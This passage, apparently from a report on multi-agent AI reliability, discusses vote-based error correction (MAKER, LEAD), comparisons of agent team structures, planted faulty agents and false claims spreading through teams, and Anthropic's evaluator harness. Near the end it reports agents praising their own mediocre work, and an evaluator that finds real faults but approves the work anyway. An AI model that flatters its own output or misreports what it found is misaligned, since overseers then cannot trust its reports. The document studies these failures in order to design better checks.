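In the financial pipeline, the second and third gates caught little that the first had missed, because all three ran the same program. But a language model may answer incorrectly on one call and correctly on the next, so calling it again can expose a mistake. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant's AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used repeated calls to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves with a small model, without an error. Their system, MAKER, calls the model several times for each move and takes a vote among the answers.

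### One call for every move

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that researchers at Apple had earlier asked reasoning models to write out whole solutions, and that the models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

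MAKER makes separate model calls for every move. Each "agent" is a single call that uses no tools and ends after one answer. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks, and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next step.

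At each step, the harness collects answers until one has k more votes than any other, so there is a check at every handoff. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format before counting votes, and calls the model again to replace them.

### How many votes a million steps need

Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and suppose that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is a pessimistic assumption, because different wrong answers would split the vote. For every sequence of votes that the right answer wins, there is a mirror image that the wrong answer wins, with all the right and wrong votes swapped. The winner always finishes k votes ahead, so the right answer's winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability

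1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With k = 1, the first answer is always accepted and the formula reduces to pˢ, the usual product of the steps' success rates. The table shows the formula's results for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Success if p = 99% | Success if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
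| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At p = 99%, each additional vote in the required lead k makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 when p is 99% and k is 4. Doubling the length of the task therefore little more than doubles the total number of votes.

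The vote works much less well if each agent makes several moves, because two answers then match only if they agree on the whole sequence. At p = 99%, an agent gets 100 moves in a row right 37% of the time, and 1,000 moves only about once in 23,000 attempts. Most of the answers then support neither the right sequence nor its closest rival. For a given k, the expected cost is proportional to

s / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)),

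where m is the number of moves per agent. The cost rises exponentially with m. Compared with one move per agent, it is about 2.7 times as high with 100 moves and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

However, the cost is only 9% higher with 10 moves per agent. In the formula, a ten-move call also costs ten times as much as a one-move call, although the model would read the instructions only once. If accuracy per move stayed the same, small groups of moves might well be cheaper than single moves.

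### The run

The researchers first tested several models on random steps from the puzzle. The models' error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, and some small models were about as accurate as reasoning models. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because it had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models. According to the formula, a lead of three votes was enough for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

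The run took more than three million calls, and all 1,048,575 moves were right. Three votes settled the great majority of steps, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round, as the theory predicts. This pattern across a million steps is good evidence that the formula describes the voting well, though one complete run can't show that the success rate is 95%. A simpler rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

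Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and put disk 13 on it. These answers listed disk 13 in two different places, which split the wrong votes and probably helped the right answer win. The wrong move was illegal, so an ordinary program that checked moves against the rules could have rejected it without a vote.

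### Why discarding answers beat repairing them

Voting removes errors that differ from call to call. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. If errors were independent and equally likely on every step, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the researchers allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens and used a program that repaired faulty formatting. Some steps were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs.

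Discarding suspect answers removed many of these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it. This gave it three apparently legal moves where the strategy allows only one. It rechecked the position repeatedly until it reached the token limit in the middle of its final answer.

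Faulty formatting was often a sign of the same kind of confusion. Repairing the format hid that sign and kept wrong answers in the vote, so the repairing program made the vote less reliable even though it recovered more answers.

Discarding a correct answer also does little harm, because the harness just makes one more short call to replace it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical theory of failures such as missing messages, treats MAKER as a large-scale example of its approach. But the paper calls the match only structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random samples where the theory uses fixed logical checks.

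MAKER's stricter program also rejected any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. This checks content, as the contracts in Maat do, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from discarding rather than repairing came from rejecting bad formatting.

### What the method requires

MAKER worked on an unusually convenient task. The designers knew each step in advance and put the strategy in every prompt. They could also compare answers exactly, since two positions of the disks are either identical or not. Two paragraphs of a market report can make the same point in different words, so a program can't as easily count them as votes for the same answer.

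The right answer also has to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. In the heat pump workflow, several agents could copy the same sales figure from a document and vote on it, which would catch an occasional copying mistake. But if most of them mistook the forecast for a measured figure, the wrong figure would win the vote.

Handoffs also have to be almost perfect. If one handoff in a million lost something the next step needed, the chance of completing the puzzle without an error would be about 35%. Voting would not help, because every voter would receive the same incomplete input. MAKER avoids this by passing on the position of every disk, which is easy in a puzzle where 20 numbers describe everything that matters.

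In most workflows an agent has to summarise its work for the next one, so information is lost at each handoff. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, modelled when dividing a task is worth this loss, given that a single agent makes more errors as its context fills up. They measured both effects for one model reconciling a ledger, and predicted that agents handling five transactions each would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than about 10 transactions. The divided system won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test shorter ledgers, where they predicted the single agent would win.

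The puzzle MAKER solved doesn't require a language model. A program of a few lines could apply the two rules in the prompt and produce all the moves in seconds. The researchers say they wanted to test whether models can carry out clear instructions over a very long run, separately from whether they can think of a strategy, so they gave the models no tools. The known solution also let them measure p before the run.

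This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't explain where the method would be useful. When people know the steps, can compare the answers exactly and have written down the strategy, they can often write a program for the task instead. Voting makes more sense for small steps that require some language understanding but still have a definite answer, such as finding last year's costs in a company filing. For such steps, p is harder to measure because somebody first has to find the right answers.

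### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

Voting can fail even when the steps and the strategy are given. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle played on a row of cells with n red checkers at one end, n blue checkers at the other and an empty cell between them. The player must swap the colours by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models received the strategy and made one move per call, either without voting or with voting that required a lead of three votes. The table also shows results for LEAD, the researchers' own method.

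| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | No voting | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

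The length of the task explains little of this. With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers per colour, but never with 15 or 17. Most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few, and one such step is enough to ruin the whole run. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on such a step and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the right one wins only 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and under 2% when it requires a lead of ten.

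The errors on these steps were often simple. When o4-mini had to copy a long row of red checkers, it tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé's comparison didn't include MAKER's step of discarding suspect answers, which they doubt would catch errors the model makes confidently. But a program that counted the checkers should have caught many of these copying errors, much as MAKER's program checked for all 20 disks. Pushkin and Abbé's results are strong evidence against relying on votes alone, but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

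LEAD gives the model a little more context on difficult steps. It first samples the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the calls agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting once from the current position and once from the previous one. The harness keeps only predictions that match the moves already made, then chooses the current move by vote. On the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right about half the time when it started from that step, but always right in the tests that started two moves earlier.

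A prompt with as little context as possible is therefore not always best, even for a single step. But the extra context greatly increases token use. With 13 checkers per colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD and 1.5 million with voting. With 17, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million with LEAD and 2.1 million with voting. The gap was larger partly because GPT-5.2's first answers often agreed on the same mistake, so the researchers had to raise the number of initial answers to 70. Qwen3 also did worse with LEAD on the 14-checker puzzle, solving it 84% of the time, compared with every time with ordinary voting.

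The difficult steps were largely different for each model. This suggests taking votes from several models, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test it.

### When nobody supplies the steps

Cognizant describes MAKER as a way to execute a known plan, and says the next step is planning and generating ideas. Its researchers have made a small start with multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Planner agents in commercial coding systems, such as Cursor's, have to divide work that is much less orderly than multiplication, which has exact answers and well-known ways to split it.

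*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) extends voting to business tasks such as processing financial documents. A planner divides the task into small actions, several different models carry out each one, and a program groups answers with similar meanings before it counts the votes. If the vote is close, the system asks for more answers. Grouping means that answers don't need identical wording to count as the same vote, but it can introduce errors, for instance if it treats two sentences with different figures as the same answer. Voting on each action also can't repair a plan that leaves out a necessary action.

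Lyzr, the company behind the system, reports 3.4 errors per million actions, a 14,700-fold improvement over a single agent. That factor equals an assumed error rate of 5% divided by the target of 3.4 per million. Patel and colleagues' calculation of the benefit of voting assumes that models err independently and rarely choose the same wrong answer. But Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to only about two independent votes, so the real improvement is likely to be far smaller.

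## Five agent team structures compared on the same tasks

The teams described so far each had one fixed structure, so we cannot tell from their results whether another structure would have spread fewer errors. Testing this requires giving differently organised teams the same tasks, models and tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a single agent and four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks.

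### Where each structure checks the work

The five structures differ in who talks to whom, and so in who can notice a mistake:

- Single: one agent does everything, in up to ten steps. Nobody else checks its work.
- Independent: three agents work on the task without communicating. A final step joins their answers together without comparing them, so there is no check.
- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, reads their results and gives them more work, for up to five rounds. It checks the results before combining them, so it acts as a gate.
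- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds and then agree on an answer. Each can challenge the others' work.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs three agents, who can also send messages to one another. Both the orchestrator and the other agents can find errors.

The independent team joined its three agents' answers without comparing them, which is an unusually weak way to use three agents. MAKER also made independent calls, but it chose between the answers by vote. The independent team's poor results are therefore not evidence against making separate attempts and then voting.

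Kim and colleagues state that all structures had the same computing budget, with an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, but their other figures don't fit this. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the centralized team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often, so with equal budgets they should have had about the same number of successes per token, but the reported number is three times as high for the single agent. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from doing more work rather than from how they divided it.

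### Gains on financial analysis, losses on planning

The table shows the best and worst team on each benchmark. The changes are relative to the single agent's average success rate, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
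| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

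Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%. Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task.

Dividing the work can do harm, as in a Minecraft planning task. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six diorite blocks in the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had a useful job. The others mainly produced messages for the team to read.

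A question about a merger, by contrast, is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and regulatory decisions, another can read the company filings, and a third can study the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other.

Checking explains only a small part of the centralized team's gain on financial analysis. The independent team had no checks, yet its success rate rose to about 55%, a gain roughly 70% as large as the centralized team's. The orchestrator's division of the work and its checks together added at most the remaining 8 percentage points.

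Every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent on software repairs. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

### What error amplification measures

The study's best-known figures are for "error amplification", with a single agent counted as 1: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. Single agents already failed on 53% of the tasks, so the 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

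Kim and colleagues use two different measures. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often (0.630/0.534). Centralized teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and failed about 1.01 times as often as single agents.

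The figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure trace-level amplification. Kim and colleagues give no formula for it, but describe it as the extra computation that results from coordination failures between agents, which they estimate from the tokens in the run records. It is hard to see how independent teams could score highest on this measure, since their agents never coordinate. In a separate count of error types, which builds on the MAST taxonomy, Kim and colleagues put coordination failures in independent teams at 0%.

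The direct counts of factual errors are easier to interpret. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than single agents, while teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer on average. Centralized teams were especially good at keeping track of earlier information, failing to use a fact they needed in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures (12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams), presumably because their agents had more messages to reconcile.

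These counts suggest that checking removes errors, but it did not make centralized teams more successful overall. Kim and colleagues also tried combining a strong and a weak model from the same company in a centralized team. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. Differences this small could be chance, but there is no evidence here that a strong model matters most in the orchestrator role.

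### Does coordination stop paying at 45%?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves fewer errors for a team to correct, while the coordination overhead remains.

The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

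0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Across that interval, the threshold moves from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

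The evidence for any threshold also depends on whether the results are treated as independent. The 0.236 is statistically significant if all 260 are independent (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for similarity among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues still call this saturation their most robust finding, because another term, the single agent's success rate on its own, passes the stricter test. But that term is positive and shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well, which is a different claim from saturation.

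The two benchmarks added later test the 45% threshold more directly. For each of 16 pairs of model and benchmark, Kim and colleagues checked whether the best of the four teams beat the single agent when the single agent's success rate was below 45%, and failed to beat it when that rate was 45% or higher. This was true in 15 cases. The exception was GPT-5 on software repairs, where the decentralized team succeeded 70% of the time and the single agent 65%.

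However, choosing the best of four teams favours the teams. On average, the four teams did better in only six of the nine cases below 45%, and worse in all seven cases at 45% or above. Each result also rests on just 20 tasks, with an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. Teams will look worse next to a single agent that got lucky on its tasks and better next to an unlucky one, which would produce some of the same pattern even if teams had no effect.

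The results therefore support trying a single agent first, and doubting that a team will help when that agent already does well. They don't establish 45% as the success rate above which teams stop helping, because on office tasks single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and decentralized teams still did slightly better.

### What the formula predicts

The full regression, with 20 parameters, explains about 37% of the variation in success rates in results not used to fit it. A four-parameter version based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Together, the coordination measures, including error amplification, add little more than one percentage point.

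Amplification is not a significant predictor by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with the single agent's success rate is significant (p = 0.022), which would mean that amplification does more damage where a single agent does well. That result remains significant after correcting for similar results within a benchmark, but not after correcting for testing 19 terms at once. The regression also cannot easily separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the five structures, because each structure has a single amplification value for all benchmarks.

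Kim and colleagues also report that the formula picks the best structure for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. However, the fitting included other results from the same benchmarks. When they applied the formula to three newer models on web research, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but a centralized or decentralized team was best each time. GPT-5.2's hybrid team scored 39%, lower than a single agent's 45%.

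The claims have become more cautious since the paper first appeared in December 2025. The earlier abstract of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* described 180 combinations on four benchmarks, a formula that explained 51% of the variation, and "three dominant effects". Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for a wider audience, presented that version's findings as the first quantitative scaling principles for agent systems. With the two added benchmarks, the formula explained only 37% of the variation. One effect, that coordination is a greater burden on tasks with many tools, was clearly significant on the original four benchmarks (p < 0.001) but not on all six (p = 0.211). The revised abstract calls only saturation robust and describes the other effects as patterns.

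Some figures in the revised paper seem not to have been updated. The paper reports an overall success rate of 46.6% for the single agent across six benchmarks, but the average of those six is 45.5%. The 46.6% figure is exactly the average of the original four benchmarks.

### Teams with one faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues compared team structures by planting errors, as Singh and Pawar did in their financial pipeline. They made one agent unreliable in each of six existing teams, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by having another model introduce errors into its messages. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

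Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in linear teams, such as MetaGPT, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to one another as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent directs or judges the others.

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams, but the advantage may come from having a second answer. In one of the two hierarchical teams, the faulty agent was one of two debaters answering the same question, and a judge saw both answers. In a linear team, the faulty agent was the only programmer. A linear team with two programmers might have resisted errors just as well.

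Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. Code that ran but did the wrong thing did more damage than code with faulty syntax, which other agents noticed more easily. Three of the teams did better when 60% of the lines in a message were wrong than when 40% were, because the other agents then asked for corrections. A planted error sometimes improved the result, because the agent that fixed it also fixed an older mistake nearby. Agents were less careful with code that came with a reassuring comment, and tended to believe the comment over the code.

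Huang and colleagues then tried two kinds of check. A "challenger" is text added to every agent's instructions, encouraging the agent to question the work it receives. An "inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message between agents. The table shows the share of programming problems solved by a linear team of an analyst, a programmer and a tester.

| Condition | No added check | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
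|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors introduced into messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

The two checks together recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to faulty instructions. But when no agent was faulty, the team solved only one more of the 164 problems with both checks, and about three fewer with the challenger alone. Experiments with planted errors can show that a check catches errors, but they overstate how much it will help a team that works normally.

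### How one false claim spreads

A higher-level agent can also be the source of the error. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim, an outdated notice about a data source, in six agent frameworks and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In chains, the claim advanced one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, with an orchestrator at the centre, it reached most agents as soon as the orchestrator accepted it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality assurance role.

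In the two star-shaped teams, the starting point made a large difference:

| Framework | Claim starts with the orchestrator | Claim starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

An orchestrator can stop many of its workers' errors, but nothing in these teams reliably stopped the orchestrator's own errors. Designers who add a central check should also add a check on the orchestrator's instructions before the workers use them.

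Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model similar to those for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ be the chance that agent i currently relies on the false claim, β the chance that it picks up the claim from one colleague who relies on it, and δ the chance that it drops the claim in a given round. In the next round, the chance is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first part is the chance that the agent keeps the claim, and the second that it newly adopts it. In the team where everyone read everyone's messages, the fitted β was 0.37. An agent with three colleagues who all relied on the claim would therefore adopt it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%, in a single round.

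The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025 in every structure tested, so the agents rarely dropped the claim without outside help. This is probably the most important result for designers, because it means more rounds of discussion will not reliably remove an error.

In the model, a claim held by few agents will spread if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) of the matrix that records who reads whose messages. If each of n agents reads all the others, ρ is n − 1. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition is never met, however reliably each agent passes the error to the next. The condition is therefore useful only for teams with loops. REPA does not have this limitation because it follows errors along each path.

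Xie and colleagues put the claim into the first agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. When they inserted a plain false claim through ordinary messages instead, it rarely reached the final result, although it did in 47% of runs in one MetaGPT setting. Claims disguised as official or urgent usually got through. So the 100% figures apply more to errors that agents have reason to trust, such as those from an outdated company document, than to random slips.

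The experiment also counted how many rounds of work relied on the false claim before it was corrected. The average was one round when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. Later corrections leave more work to redo, as they would in almost any workflow, but this result doesn't show that they are less likely to succeed.

### A layer that tracks claims

To contain such errors, Xie and colleagues added a program between the agents without changing the team's structure. The program splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender with the evidence and asks for a correction. After a limited number of attempts, it removes the claim.

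The layer has three modes for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. In fast mode, it labels them as uncertain and passes them on. In balanced mode, it looks for evidence only when a claim comes from an influential agent, such as an orchestrator. In strict mode, it looks for evidence on every uncertain claim.

The table compares the layer with three alternatives: agents that review their own messages, a filter that checks whole messages (AGrail), and a program that controls which agent may act next. Every run contained a planted claim.

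| Protection | Final result free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Control of the order of agents | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Tracking layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Tracking layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Tracking layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

AGrail and the control program kept out most false claims mainly by preventing the team from finishing its work. If the researchers had counted only the false claims that got through, both would have looked fairly effective.

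The fast mode achieved most of the benefit with much less overhead than the strict mode. It did worst with LangGraph, where only 58% of the results were free of one type of disguised claim.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict version to see which ones mattered. Without any protection, 2.2% of the final results were free of the claim. The share was only 3.1% when the layer examined every claim but could not block or return messages, although these runs used almost five times as many tokens. Singh and Pawar's end check, which could report wrong figures but not have them corrected, was similarly ineffective. Splitting the messages into claims also helped, since the share fell to 40% when the layer judged each message as a whole.

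The layer looked for evidence in a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a company might not have a similar one for its own work. The researchers also counted a result as a success if it was usable and free of the planted claim, whether or not the rest was correct. These figures therefore don't show how many true claims the layer sent back, or whether it would improve the work of a team with no planted error.

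## Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator for building applications

In those experiments, researchers knew which false claim to look for because they had planted it, but in ordinary work a checking agent has to find faults that nobody has listed and then insist on a repair. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an employee's account of a harness meant to do this, *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026). Rajasekaran reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is plainly mediocre, so the harness has one agent build an application and another judge it.

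### A plan without technical details

The harness turns a request of one to four sentences into a working web application. It has three agents, which all ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in the first version:

- The planner expands the request into a product specification.
- The generator writes the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- The evaluator tests the application after each sprint and decides whether the sprint passes.

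The planner describes what the product should do and outlines the technical design, but leaves the details to the generator. Rajasekaran worried that a wrong detail in the specification would cascade into all the code built on it. An earlier Anthropic harness had this problem. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explained that its first agent could list hundreds of features, which forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

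A high-level specification is too vague to test, so the generator and the evaluator agree on a "sprint contract" before each sprint. The generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator objects if the scope is too large, the tests are weak or edge cases are missing. They exchange files until they agree, and the generator starts writing code only after that. The contract for a single sprint could contain 27 criteria. Because the agents write the contract themselves, a requirement that both overlook may go untested.

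The evaluator uses Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It then scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below its threshold, the sprint fails regardless of the other scores, and the generator receives detailed feedback.

Rajasekaran had first tried this approach on web page design, with 5 to 15 rounds of feedback per page. Later versions were generally better, although Rajasekaran often preferred one from a middle round. The generator, as well as the evaluator, had received the grading criteria, and even its first versions, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Some of the benefit of an evaluator may therefore come from telling the generator in advance how its work will be judged.

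### One game maker, built twice

To test the full harness, Rajasekaran asked it to build a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the finished games. Rajasekaran also gave the same request to a single agent.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Editors | Wasted space, rigid workflow | More features, better layout |
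| Playing the game | Characters did not respond to input | Playable, with some faults |

The single agent's program looked finished, but the connection between the characters and the code that ran the game was broken. The harness had a much larger task, because the planner had expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. Its game worked, though a character could overlap a platform after landing on it, and Rajasekaran could not jump over a wall that blocked one level.

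The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the generator to act on:

| The contract required | The evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with tiles | Tiles appeared only where the drag started and ended |
| The user can delete a character's starting point | The delete key needed two values, but a click set only one |
| The user can reorder the frames of an animation | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

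According to Prabaker and Wilson, the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, did not catch the last of these faults. The fault appeared when the evaluator used the application.

The comparison had only one run per condition, and Rajasekaran judged both results knowing which was which. The harness also cost 22 times as much as the single agent, enough to pay for 22 single-agent attempts or for one agent to keep testing and repairing its own program. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the planner, the contracts, the evaluator or the extra work.

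### Finding a fault and approving it anyway

At first, the evaluator identified real faults, decided they were unimportant, and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler faults. The Claude reviewers in *More Effort or a Different Model?* similarly approved many repairs after naming a specific fault in them.

Rajasekaran retuned the evaluator by reading its logs, looking for verdicts a person would have disagreed with, and changing its instructions. After several rounds, its grading seemed reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly. Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. However, he does not report the number of false alarms, which stricter instructions could easily increase.

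The Anthropic team also tried showing the evaluator the generator's record of its work, but preferred a structured handoff. Prabaker and Wilson say this is because the generator's mistaken confidence can carry over to the evaluator.

Other information can also mislead an evaluator, even when it has checked the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had correctly moved 21 files, but the judging agent received a false note saying that an expert had found the task unsuccessful. The judge confirmed that all 21 files were in place, but then adopted a reading of the task that it called "debatable", marked the requirement as unmet and gave a score of 45%. Fixed thresholds would not prevent this, because the model still assigns the scores.

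### Removing parts for a stronger model

Rajasekaran treats each part of a harness as an assumption that the model can't do something alone. A better model may make that assumption false. For example, Anthropic's earlier harness cleared the context between sessions because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached its context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the harness used for the game maker left out the resets.

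The release of Opus 4.6 was a reason to simplify further. Rajasekaran first removed many parts at once, but could not match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. The sprints were unnecessary because the new model could build coherently for over two hours without them. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious programs without it. The evaluator now tested the application after the whole build, but could still send the work back.

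Rajasekaran tested this version with a request for a "fully featured" music production program that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 min | $4.06 |
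| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The first evaluation found that the program looked impressive but that several core features were only for show. For example, users could not move audio clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. The second found that the record button did not record and that users could not split clips. The three evaluations cost only about $10, but the two rebuilds that followed cost another $43. Evaluations and rebuilds together made up about 43% of the total cost, so the evaluator's token use alone understates the cost of checking.

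The finished program could produce a short piece of music from written instructions, but the program was far from professional quality. Claude could not hear the music, and Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought it was poor. An evaluator can operate every control correctly and still miss a fault that its tools can't detect.

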